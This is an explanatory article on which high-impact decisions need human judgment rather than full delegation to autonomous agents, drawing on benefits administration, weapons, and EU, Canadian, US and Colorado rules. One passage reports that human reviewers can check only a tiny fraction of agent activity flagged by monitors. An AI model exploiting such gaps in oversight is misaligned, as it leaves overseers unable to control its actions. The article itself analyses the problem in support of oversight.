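# Human oversight of autonomous agents: which high-impact decisions cannot be fully delegated to machines, and why

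## What it means to delegate a decision to a machine

Human oversight of autonomous agents means keeping people in charge of AI systems that act by themselves. Many laws, military policies and company rules contain some form of the principle that a person must judge the particular case before a decision takes effect if it would affect people in ways that are severe, hard to reverse or very widespread. The principle applies however capable the machine is.

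The way Scotland's benefits agency, Social Security Scotland, handles claims already fits this principle. When a parent applies for Scottish Child Payment, a computer checks the claim against the award criteria. If the family meets them, the computer makes the award without an official looking at the claim. If the family does not, a case worker assesses the claim by hand. The agency automates only outcomes that favour the claimant, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. If the agency replaced that computer with an AI system that could also refuse claims, the system might read the application, ask the family for bank statements, compare them with tax records, conclude that the family earns too much and send the refusal letter. The principle rules out this arrangement, in which a family loses money it may depend on and no official has opened the file.

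California's SB 1248, a bill from the 2025–26 legislative session, comes close to the Scottish model. It would require a human to review any automated output that suggests a person is ineligible before a state agency acts against that person. By contrast, RNZ (2025) reported that a clause in a New Zealand bill would let automated systems impose sanctions on benefit claimants, though the ministry concerned said it had no plans to use automation that way.

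### What an agent does

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world, through software or machinery, without a person directing each step. The imagined replacement for the Scottish computer qualifies because it decides for itself which records to ask for, whether to follow up on a missing payslip, and when it has enough information. The existing computer does not, since it runs through a fixed checklist and stops.

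People delegated decisions to machines long before today's AI, and doing so doesn't require an agent. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows officials to use computers to make benefit decisions. The barristers' magazine Counsel points out that this presumes humans remain responsible for how those computers operate. With agents, people can now also delegate the work that leads up to a decision and the checking of that work.

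It helps to separate execution, review and decision-making, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) does in studying how AI developers are turning their own research over to agents. Execution is doing the work, such as writing code or preparing data. Review means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making covers setting the direction of the work and authorizing it. Authorization is the go/no-go approval of steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the approval were wrong.

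The same division fits a benefits office. Collecting the bank statements and adding up the income is execution. Checking the sum is review, choosing which families to investigate is direction-setting, and refusing a claim is authorization. An office could hand over all of the execution and most of the review to an agent and still respect the principle, provided that an official decides each refusal. A reviewer who confirms that the agent added up the income correctly has not yet decided that the family should go without the money. It is less clear whether the office could also delegate direction-setting, because an agent that chooses whom to investigate determines whose payments are at risk, even though it refuses no claims itself.

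### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. This vocabulary is most settled for weapons, so the clearest examples come from that field.

With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. According to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, the Patriot anti-missile system can select targets by itself, but an operator has to press a "Confirm" button before it engages them.

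With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of such weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. It finds, tracks and fires at them without waiting for permission because the crew may have only seconds to respond, but the crew can stop it.

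When a human is out of the loop, a machine acts without anyone approving or supervising its individual decisions. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, gives the example of a sentry gun that selects and engages any moving object within a set area once a commander switches it on.

These labels can mislead unless the speaker names the decision they apply to. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and launches. The missile then flies to the expected area, turns on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. A human is in the loop for the decision to attack, but not for the guidance.

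### Full delegation

Full delegation here means that a machine decides a particular case and no person judges that case before the decision takes effect.

Under this definition, a later appeal doesn't count as human involvement, because whoever hears it judges the case only after the family has lost the money. Clicking "approve" without considering the case doesn't count either, because the involvement has to be meaningful. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* calls for a person with the authority and competence to change the outcome. *Types of handoff to AIs* likewise counts a decision as handed over when a person is technically in the loop but in practice does whatever the AI recommends.

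Whether delegation is full also depends on the decision and how it is made, so the same machine may make one decision entirely and only contribute to another. Social Security Scotland fully delegates awards of Scottish Child Payment but not refusals, though both start with the same form and the same computer.

An on-the-loop arrangement may also be full delegation or stop short of it. If a member of the Phalanx crew has time to assess an incoming object and lets the gun fire, a person has judged that case. If objects arrive too fast for anyone to assess, the gun decides those cases alone and the crew's override makes no difference. The ability to intervene therefore prevents full delegation only if someone can use it in time on the case at hand.

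### Did a human delegate everything anyway?

One of the Asilomar principles, a set of 23 guidelines for AI, holds that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said it was unclear what would violate this principle, a difficulty that could make it empty. People build and deploy AI systems, so in some sense a human has delegated every decision such a system makes. The person in charge of a walking robot doesn't decide where each foot lands, but has accepted that the robot will decide, so long as its steps don't conflict with a higher-level command. If that is enough for human control, then an agent that refuses benefit claims is also under human control, because someone at the agency switched it on.

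The phrase "delegated by a human" conflates choosing to use a machine for a class of cases with judging a particular case. The official who switches on the refusing agent makes a choice about all future claims of a certain type, most of them from families who have not yet applied. That official knows nothing about the family whose claim arrives next March, and neither does anyone else at the agency when the refusal goes out. Greene is right that a human always makes the choice to use the machine. For high-impact decisions, the principle also requires a human to judge the particular case, and an agency can fail to provide that judgment.

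The same distinction applies to the weapons examples. The commander who turns on the sentry gun has chosen an area and a period of time, but has not judged any of the people who will walk into that area. The pilot who launches the AMRAAM has judged that a particular aircraft is hostile, but if the missile's radar picks up a different aircraft, nobody has judged that one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) reports that American military policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under this definition, the human makes a choice about the class of targets by activating the weapon, which can then select each target without another human choice.

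Deciding a rule and deciding the cases under it are not always far apart. Where the criteria are few and fixed, the people who write them can predict what the computer will do with any set of facts, so they have very nearly decided the cases themselves. That is one reason few people worry about a computer that awards a child payment from a checklist; another is that the claimant gets the money.

But the objection weakens as machines become more flexible, because we can infer less about an individual decision from the choice to delegate the whole class. Greene explained why. An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee must not murder anyone, break the law or spend all the company's money on it. The employer relies on unwritten background assumptions. With a machine that can act just as flexibly, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating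 everything?" The person who starts such a system has approved a goal. It is a stretch to say that they have also approved whatever the system later does to reach it, since they could not have listed those actions beforehand.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task differs from merely splitting it up because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, and with them accountability for the result. A fully autonomous agent, at the far end of their scale, could pursue any number of sub-goals without checks or permissions. People would need to trust such an agent with moral decisions, and the authors doubt that people will ever choose to permit this, given how poorly current agents handle such decisions.

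### What the principle does not require

The principle allows machines to advise. The Patriot proposes targets, and California's bill assumes that automated systems will continue to make recommendations. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that several American states, including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia, have invested in AI that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. Whether this amounts to full delegation depends on whether a flag prompts a case worker to investigate or automatically stops the payment. Advice can also become a decision in practice. One commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs* imagines a president who makes every decision personally, but always from briefings written by an AI system. This is a reason to ask how much the president can find out independently, not to ban the briefings.

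A person also does not have to approve every step. The benefits agent may open hundreds of documents, draft letters and redo its calculations without asking anyone, just as the robot places its own feet. Requiring approval for each step could even weaken oversight, if the official spends the day approving document requests and has no attention left for the refusal at the end.

Requiring that people be able to shut an AI system down is different from requiring that a person make certain decisions, though the two are often confused. A commander can switch off the sentry gun at any moment, but as Reitinger observes, it is still a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own. An off switch limits how long a machine keeps acting, but it doesn't ensure that a person decided on the actions already taken. Conversely, a system that is very hard to switch off might still need an official's decision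 before it can refuse any claim. *Types of handoff to AIs* draws a related distinction between handing AI systems trust, which means putting them in a position to do serious harm if they chose to, and handing them decisions. A nonprofit's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would always obey it and would leave if dismissed, yet not hire the candidate because the two want different things for the organisation. Similarly, people can have good reasons not to delegate a decision to a machine they are confident they can stop.

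### Why agents make the question harder

Older automated systems mostly made one kind of decision at one point in a process, so an office could station a person there. Agents take many linked actions in quick succession. Management researchers use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to agents, asking how many one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

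The companies that use agents most heavily already have them taking far more actions than people could approve one by one. The AI developer Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and human staff look at about 50 of them. Sessions with its model Claude also spend around 80% of their time idle, by Anthropic's account, waiting for a human to respond. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the volume and speed of the output force reviewers either to approve it without judging it or to pass the review to more agents.

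Public bodies feel the same pressure simply because they are short of staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts. Rojas would let agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. This may well be sensible for much IT work, but using it to decide who gets food assistance would be full delegation, because the report arrives after the decision.

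When an agent acts through a long series of steps, it can also be hard to tell where the decision is. Suppose the benefits agent never issues a refusal. It asks a parent for a missing payslip, sets a deadline of ten days, hears nothing and closes the claim as incomplete. Each step looks like routine administration, but the family gets no money. A rule that reserves refusals for people therefore has to treat this kind of closure as a refusal.

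## What makes a decision high-impact

When an agent closes a family's claim as incomplete, the family may lose a week's or a year's money, and may or may not recover it. The same fault may affect one family or thousands. These are separate features of a decision, and a rule about high-impact decisions has to specify which of them count.

### Severity, reversibility, reach and consent

Severity and reversibility are separate properties of a decision, though they often go together. Suppose a bank's fraud software freezes a customer's only account on a Friday evening. The effect is severe because she can't buy food or pay her rent, but a bank employee can lift the freeze in seconds. If a photo service deletes a folder of blurry duplicates and keeps no backup, the loss is permanent but barely matters.

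Reversing a decision doesn't always reverse its effects. If a bank takes a month to lift a freeze on a customer's account and her landlord evicts her in the meantime, unlocking the account won't give her back her home. A decision is therefore reversible only if someone can undo its effects soon enough to help.

Permanence should count as raising the stakes of a decision whose effects already matter. Deleting the only photographs of someone's dead parent would therefore be high-impact, but deleting duplicates would not. Permanence isn't enough by itself because even sending an email is permanent, and an agent that had to leave every permanent act to people couldn't work at all.

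The number of people affected varies independently of both. A prison sentence falls on one person and may ruin their life. If an agent rounds a million families' weekly benefit down by 50 pence, each family loses £26 a year, which many would never notice, but together they lose £26 million.

Consent and the ability to contest a decision also matter, separately from the size of the loss. Someone who loses £500 through a trading program she set up knew the risk, but someone who loses £500 because a benefits agent cut his payment never agreed to the arrangement and can't take his claim to a rival agency. Being able to contest a decision is also distinct from reversibility. A bank can lift an account freeze with a click, but that doesn't help a customer who can't reach anyone to ask.

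### Where official texts draw the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers solely automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit that a statute provides has a legal effect. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. Legal effects have no minimum size, so even a 50-pence cut to a statutory benefit probably qualifies. A decision that doesn't change someone's legal position is covered only if it significantly affects that individual, regardless of how many other people it affects.

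The EU's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses. Annex III names uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice, and a system intended for one of them is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would keep that exemption narrow. Cooper, Hansen and colleagues (2026) explain in *EU AI Act Update* that under the draft, a system doesn't qualify for the exemption if it profiles people or materially influences the outcome. Adding a human to the process doesn't by itself remove the high-risk label. The rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

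The list uses the area of life affected as a proxy for severity, though the draft adds some judgment about individual effects. In employment, Cooper and colleagues report, "decision" includes omissions but not day-to-day matters such as office assignments. Definitively suspending a gig worker's platform account may count even if it doesn't formally end the working relationship, because it cuts the worker off from their work. The test here is the decision's effect on the person rather than its legal form.

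Canada's federal government grades automated decision systems on the four impact levels in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In the directive's 2023 text, Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are often reversible and brief. Level IV decisions have very high impact, and their effects are often irreversible and perpetual. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and the draft it had consulted on, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept this pairing. The levels therefore fit only decisions whose severity and permanence rise together. The frozen bank account, if a department could cause one, would fit none of them, because its effects are severe but reversible.

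In practice, a questionnaire determines a project's impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and a project reaches Level III, where a human must make the final decision, at 51% of the maximum. The questions about impact are worth at most 52 points and the question about the type of decision is worth 8, so a system with full marks on both and none elsewhere would score 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows that the level depends on much besides the harm a decision can do. Questions about data alone are worth up to 55 points. Departments must also pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a system can get a lower level because its department knows less about it.

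US federal agencies use the category "high-impact AI", which the White House budget office created in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. It replaced the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" in any of six areas, including civil rights, access to jobs or housing, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets. Any one of those four kinds of effect is enough, so "principal basis" is often the harder test to meet.

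*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) explains how agencies should apply that test when they recruit. If an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion, the AI output generally isn't a principal basis for the decision. If officials merely ratify the output, it is a principal basis, regardless of the written procedure. This is a sensible way to classify uses of AI, but it combines how much a decision matters with how much of it the machine makes. Rejection matters just as much to an applicant when a human decides. Anyone choosing which decisions to reserve for people therefore needs to measure impact first. Otherwise, adding a human reviewer will seem to make a decision less important.

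Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) defines a "consequential decision" separately from its test of whether software "materially influences" that decision. A consequential decision is one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Pricing also counts if it is likely to restrict access. The law excludes low-stakes and routine decisions, but it has no scale of severity, so selection for a summer job and for a career both qualify. It replaced a 2024 act that never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026) and is due to start on 1 January 2027. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

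### Many small decisions

A delivery company might use software to assign jobs to the drivers it employs, with slightly worse-paid jobs going to drivers with lower punctuality ratings. If these drivers lose about 50 cents per job, each would lose about $2,200 a year at 20 jobs a day and 220 days a year, even though no manager decided to cut anyone's pay.

The outcome depends on whether a law applies its threshold to each decision or to the system that makes them. Under the GDPR, a single 50-cent assignment is hardly significant, so Article 22 doesn't apply unless a court treats a year's assignments as one decision. The AI Act does apply, because Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks according to personal traits or behaviour, and Cooper and colleagues note that the draft guidelines count punctuality among these. The classification covers the software as a whole, however little each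 job matters.

Colorado's law is less clear. It excludes "workflow management" only when that management does not materially influence pay, among other things, and it doesn't specify the period over which to judge that influence. The software clearly influences pay over a year, but arguably not over one delivery.

Small losses are harder to catch when they are spread across many people than when they accumulate on one person. If an insurer's pricing agent adds a dollar to each of a million customers' premiums, no customer loses access to insurance or suffers a significant effect. The Canadian and US federal definitions don't apply to private insurers, and they would do little to catch these losses if they did. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists high volumes and large numbers of clients as reasons to review an assessment more often, but its descriptions of the four impact levels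 don't mention how many people are affected. The US definition covers public safety and critical infrastructure, where a failure can hurt many people at once, but has no provision for adding up minor losses.

### Steps that are harmless one at a time

An agent can also reach a severe result through steps that each look minor. Asked to cut storage costs, it might move old case files to a cheaper archive, set the archive to clear itself after 30 days, and switch off the warning emails to reduce clutter. Someone could easily undo any of these steps that day, but a month later the files would be gone. If the company required approval only for actions labelled "delete", it would never receive a request.

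Since people can't check every step an agent takes, a threshold has to apply to where the steps lead.

The EU's draft guidelines take this approach and would require providers to assess an agentic system as a whole. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that providers could not avoid the high-risk label by splitting the system into parts. Only a component that is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose could stay outside. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* reaches a similar result by including systems that make one or more decisions in a series leading to a final one. The benefits agent that closes claims as incomplete does some tasks that the guide lists as clerical and outside the directive, such as checking a form for blank fields and sending an automatic email. But it also judges whether to keep the claim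 open, which contributes to whether the family gets paid. Colorado's definition covers an "action" about eligibility as well as a decision, so closing the claim should count there too.

The US federal test is harder to apply to chains of AI outputs, because an outcome may rest on a dozen outputs, none of which is the principal basis. Kupor addresses one version of this problem, in which AI drafts the qualification requirements for a job. The drafting rejects nobody, but the requirements later determine who gets through. Agencies should therefore treat the drafting as high-impact unless they independently validate the requirements and document the validation before using them.

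### Rankings and defaults

Between 2015 and 2020, Britain's Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. *When is a decision automated?* recounts that officers gave more scrutiny to applicants rated as riskier. The tool itself refused nobody, but an officer who expects to find problems in one group of applications, and has more time to look for them there, will probably find more of them.

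If recruitment software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the other 380 are eliminated without anyone deciding to reject them. Article 22 of the GDPR fits this case poorly because a person makes the appointment, although the EU's top court held in SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be the decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The other definitions fit better. Annex III of the EU AI Act includes filtering job applications, Colorado counts ranking as a form of material influence, and US agencies must presume that ranking candidates is high-impact unless they document why it isn't. Canada's guide covers résumé screening and sorting by machine-defined criteria, but not sorting by simple rules set in legislation, such as age or province, even though such a rule could affect who gets scrutinized just as strongly.

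Defaults are the hardest of these to catch, because the person affected appears to make the choice. Suppose an insurance comparison site preselects one health plan and most visitors leave it selected. Nobody has made a decision about them, and on paper they consented. Colorado's law expressly excludes search and product recommendations. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and the site does neither.

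| Definition | Many small decisions | Chained steps | Rankings and defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Misses, unless each has a legal effect | Catches if the whole chain is automated and the result is significant | Mostly misses if a person formally decides |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Catches for listed uses | Catches for listed uses | Catches rankings for listed uses; misses most defaults |
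| Canada's impact levels | Covers the system, but may rate it low | Catches | Catches most rankings; misses sorting by simple legislated rules |
| US "high-impact AI" | Probably misses | Uncertain if no single output is the principal basis | Presumes applicant rankings are high-impact |
| Colorado "consequential decision" | Uncertain | Catches if a step materially influences the outcome | Catches applicant rankings; excludes search and recommendations |

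The AI Act and Canada's directive handle chains of decisions best because they apply to whole systems or whole series of decisions. But the Act does not cover a use missing from Annex III, however much harm it does, and Canada's directive binds only federal departments. None of the five sets a threshold for the number of people affected. An organisation choosing which decisions to keep for people would have to add up the effects itself, across all the steps an agent takes and everyone it deals with, over months as well as in single cases.

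## Reasons that hold however good the machine is

A machine may make some high-impact decisions better than people do. The high stakes then seem like a reason to use the machine, because each mistake does so much harm. Anyone who wants a person to make those decisions needs a reason that doesn't depend on the machine's mistakes.

We can look for a reason that holds however good the machine is by imagining a sentencing machine that errs less often than any court. Juries still decide guilt. The machine then reads the whole file, including anything the defendant wants to add, sets the sentence and writes out its reasons. Panels of senior judges with unlimited time have reviewed thousands of sentences, and would change 2% of the machine's and 8% of the courts'. In one case, a jury convicts a bookkeeper of stealing £40,000 from her employer. The machine gives her three years, as a good judge would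 have, and she goes to prison without any judge having opened her file. The question is whether anyone has wronged her.

Scott Robbins, who writes on the ethics of AI, argues in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) that we cannot say how effective a machine is when its outputs are evaluations. On this view, the panels measured how closely the machine agrees with senior judges, not how often it is right. If he is right, we could never know that we had such a machine. But the case against letting it decide probably doesn't rest entirely on our inability to check it, so we will assume the figures are accurate.

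The EU has already committed itself to the idea that some reason for human oversight holds however good the machine is. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, traces the AI Act's oversight duty to respect for human autonomy, which is supposed to hold even where a system is more capable than a person. But a defendant who would do better with the machine could fairly ask for an argument to support that commitment.

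### Someone has to answer for the sentence

One argument starts from accountability:

1. When the state deliberately does something grave to a person, some human being must be able to answer for having done it to that person.
2. A machine cannot answer for it.
3. A human being can answer for a particular decision only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the facts of the case and could have decided differently.
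4. Under full delegation, nobody had that control over the bookkeeper's sentence.
5. So nobody can answer for her sentence, and the state should not have let the machine decide alone.

The premise about control draws on *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argues that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict what those machines will do and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. In the paper's first example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned from crossing similar ground, and falls into the same hole. The technician gave no command. The programmer wrote a sound program, and the vehicle gathered its data after landing. This is a responsibility gap, in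 which a machine causes harm and we cannot fairly hold any person responsible for it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked the same question about an autonomous weapon that does something we would call a war crime if a soldier did it. He considered blaming the people who designed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. If we insist on blaming the officer, Sparrow objects, officers will sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). The bookkeeper could try to blame the same candidates, but the developers have never heard of her, and the justice minister, who approved the machine for every conviction in the country, knows nothing about hers.

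The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Matthias says a person can be responsible in two senses. They can explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or other people can rightly resent, thank, censure or praise them. The sentencing machine does something like the first, since it writes out its reasons, but it is much harder to see what resenting it would achieve. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and looks for reasons to punish robots anyway. If punishment were only a way of improving future behaviour, we could call retraining the machine its punishment. But a judge who answers for a bad sentence also has to face having wronged someone, and nobody has shown that a machine can do that. The premise that a machine can't answer for a sentence in this way looks safe for current systems,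 though it isn't a truth about all possible machines.

### Isn't the ministry responsible?

The premise that only someone with control over the case can answer for it is more open to challenge. Organisations regularly answer for things that nobody in them judged. A railway company pays when a signal fails, and the justice ministry could compensate the bookkeeper for every month she wrongly served. Matthias himself notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are no one's fault. Schulzke gives Sparrow a similar answer in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, would add that calling a system "autonomous" hides the people who chose its training, its permissions and where to use it.

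Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that machine decisions do have human reasons behind them, because designers supply those reasons in advance when they choose the data, the features and the goal. He thinks reasons written into code may even be harder to tamper with afterwards than the reasons a court gives.

This shows that somebody can answer for the machine, but it is less clear that anybody can answer for the prison sentence. If the bookkeeper asks why she got three years, the minister can explain why the ministry bought the machine and read out the reasons it generated. He can't tell her what he weighed in her case, because he weighed nothing. If he then reviews her file and concludes that three years is right, a person will have judged her case, as the principle requires, but only after she was imprisoned.

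Whether she needs that kind of answer depends on what has happened to her. Passengers in a derailed train want compensation and a repaired signal, but they don't ask anyone to justify the derailment, because nobody intended it. When the state sends the bookkeeper to prison, it deliberately makes her life worse because of what she did, and claims that she deserves it. So the argument is much more plausible for decisions that deliberately make particular people worse off than for machine-caused harm in general. In another of Matthias's cases, a learning lift strands an executive on the 34th floor, and it seems to matter little that no person judged that this should happen.

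Danaher has argued elsewhere that some responsibility gaps may be welcome, because some choices are tragic, meaning that whoever makes them does something terrible whatever they choose. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has to fail one of them, and may carry the guilt for life. If a machine chose, no doctor would have to carry it. This seems right for such cases, and it counts against any rule that someone must always be to blame. It is less persuasive about sentencing, because the state decides what to punish and how severely, whereas the doctor did not create the shortage. Handing the sentence to a machine would also spare the judge guilt without helping the bookkeeper who receives it.

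Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, has a different way of deciding where accountability requires a person, which is to sort machines' outputs by the kind of term they apply. "Man", "black bag" and "inside" are descriptive. "Suspicious" is what philosophers call a thick evaluative term, because it describes someone and also implies that something is bad about them. "Bad" is a thin evaluative term, because it evaluates but describes almost nothing. Robbins would let machines apply only descriptive terms. A camera system could report that a man is alone and loitering, and a person would decide whether that makes him suspicious. In the bookkeeper's case, the machine could report that she took £40,000 over three years, had repaid half the money and had no earlier convictions, and a judge would decide what she deserves.

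The rule is attractive because it leaves value judgments to a person. But description and evaluation are hard to separate even in Robbins's own example, since "loitering" usually means hanging around without a good reason, which is already a criticism. "Took advantage of her employer's trust" would raise the same problem in a case summary. One of the four reasons he gives in *What machines shouldn't do* is that contemporary AI cannot supply the considerations that justify an evaluation. That reason may stop applying, since the sentencing machine does supply considerations. Robbins would then have to rely on his other claims, that machines lack the moral agency to evaluate and that they should not be in a position to change our values. If courts copied the weight the machine gives to a breach of trust, that weight would in time become the legal standard.

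### The person who takes the blame

A government that accepted the accountability argument might try to satisfy it with little effort by having the machine draft every criminal sentence and a judge sign it. If the bookkeeper's sentence turned out to be wrong, the judge's name would be on it.

That judge can become a "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who had little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people behind it.

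One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. The operators made the accident worse, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to "Human Error" in a front-page headline.

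The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to the case of the signing judge. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. They misread what was happening, and the plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish points out that under the certification rules an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This autopilot did, so under those rules only the pilots could have failed.

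Human operators don't always become the crumple zone that absorbs the blame when a machine fails. In its known accidents, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave six patients massive overdoses, and people blamed the manufacturer. The operators' only sign that anything had gone wrong was patients complaining of pain. Elish also notes that investigators had spent months on the fault before the accidents became public. The risk of being blamed is greatest for someone who looks, from outside, as if they could have stepped in.

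A judge's signature on a machine-written sentence may not show who decided it. Nevada has planned a similar arrangement for unemployment benefits. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would then review the recommendation and sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Some claims may need only five minutes, but a referee cannot read the forty-page transcript of a contested case in that time. The claimant then knows from the signature whom to complain about, but not who decided her claim.

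The accountability argument therefore supports requiring a person who knows the facts and could decide differently, not merely a human name. A judge in name only meets neither condition, so adding one leaves the responsibility gap open and makes it harder to see. It also wrongs the judge, who takes the blame for a sentence that someone else's machine produced.

The person nearest the machine may not always get the blame. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports experiments in which people tended to place responsibility further up the chain of command when work was delegated to AI. Blame may move up when the machine replaces a worker but stay with the worker when one remains beside it. If so, keeping a human in a nominal role is worse than having no human there.

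### Someone who can grasp what three years means

Suppose the state found a way to hold someone properly responsible for every sentence. The bookkeeper might still object that nobody had thought about her. That complaint gives an argument from dignity:

1. When an authority makes a decision that could change the course of a person's life, it owes that person consideration by someone who can grasp what living with the result would be like.
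2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. Under full delegation, nobody else considers the case.
4. So the court has failed to give the bookkeeper something it owed her, even if three years is the right sentence.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka defends a reason for human decision-making that she says holds even when an AI system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her main cases are judges with defendants and doctors with patients, where one person's role already gives them duties to the other. She argues that a defendant is entitled to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply as moral agents. In her view, part of that respect is that somebody "bears the moral weight" by endorsing this sentence for this person while aware of what it will do to her life. An official who only reports the machine's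 output hasn't done that. Sparrow has made a related argument about weapons, to which *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that widely accepted weapons convey no more respect than autonomous ones.

A separate objection, easily confused with this one, is about statistics. Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by postcodes and probabilities, and Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, has defended an ideal of individual justice on which each person gets a decision on the merits of their own case. But a machine can take in individual evidence, and human judges generalise too. Huq borrows an example to show when the difference between statistical and individual evidence matters. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because of those odds, while a friend walks past and sees blue. If the screen turns out to have been another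 colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but there is reason to check the friend's eyesight. Huq allows that blaming people may require the friend's kind of evidence, which depends on the facts of the case. A machine that guessed from the bookkeeper's postcode that she had probably stolen before would be using the owner's kind, while one that read her bank records would be using the friend's. The objection is therefore to the owner's kind of evidence, whether a person or a machine uses it, and it doesn't apply to the sentencing machine.

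Huq's objection to the dignity argument itself is more troublesome. He argues that human hearings often don't show the respect people assume they do. Defendants and welfare claimants often stand before an official who ranks them in minutes, may dislike them, and airs their failings in public. A machine doesn't show contempt, and Huq notes that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Many defendants already understand criminal procedure no better than they would an algorithm. And our children may find machine decisions merely sensible, in which case the demand for a human comes close to an "aesthetic preference" about how we deal with the state.

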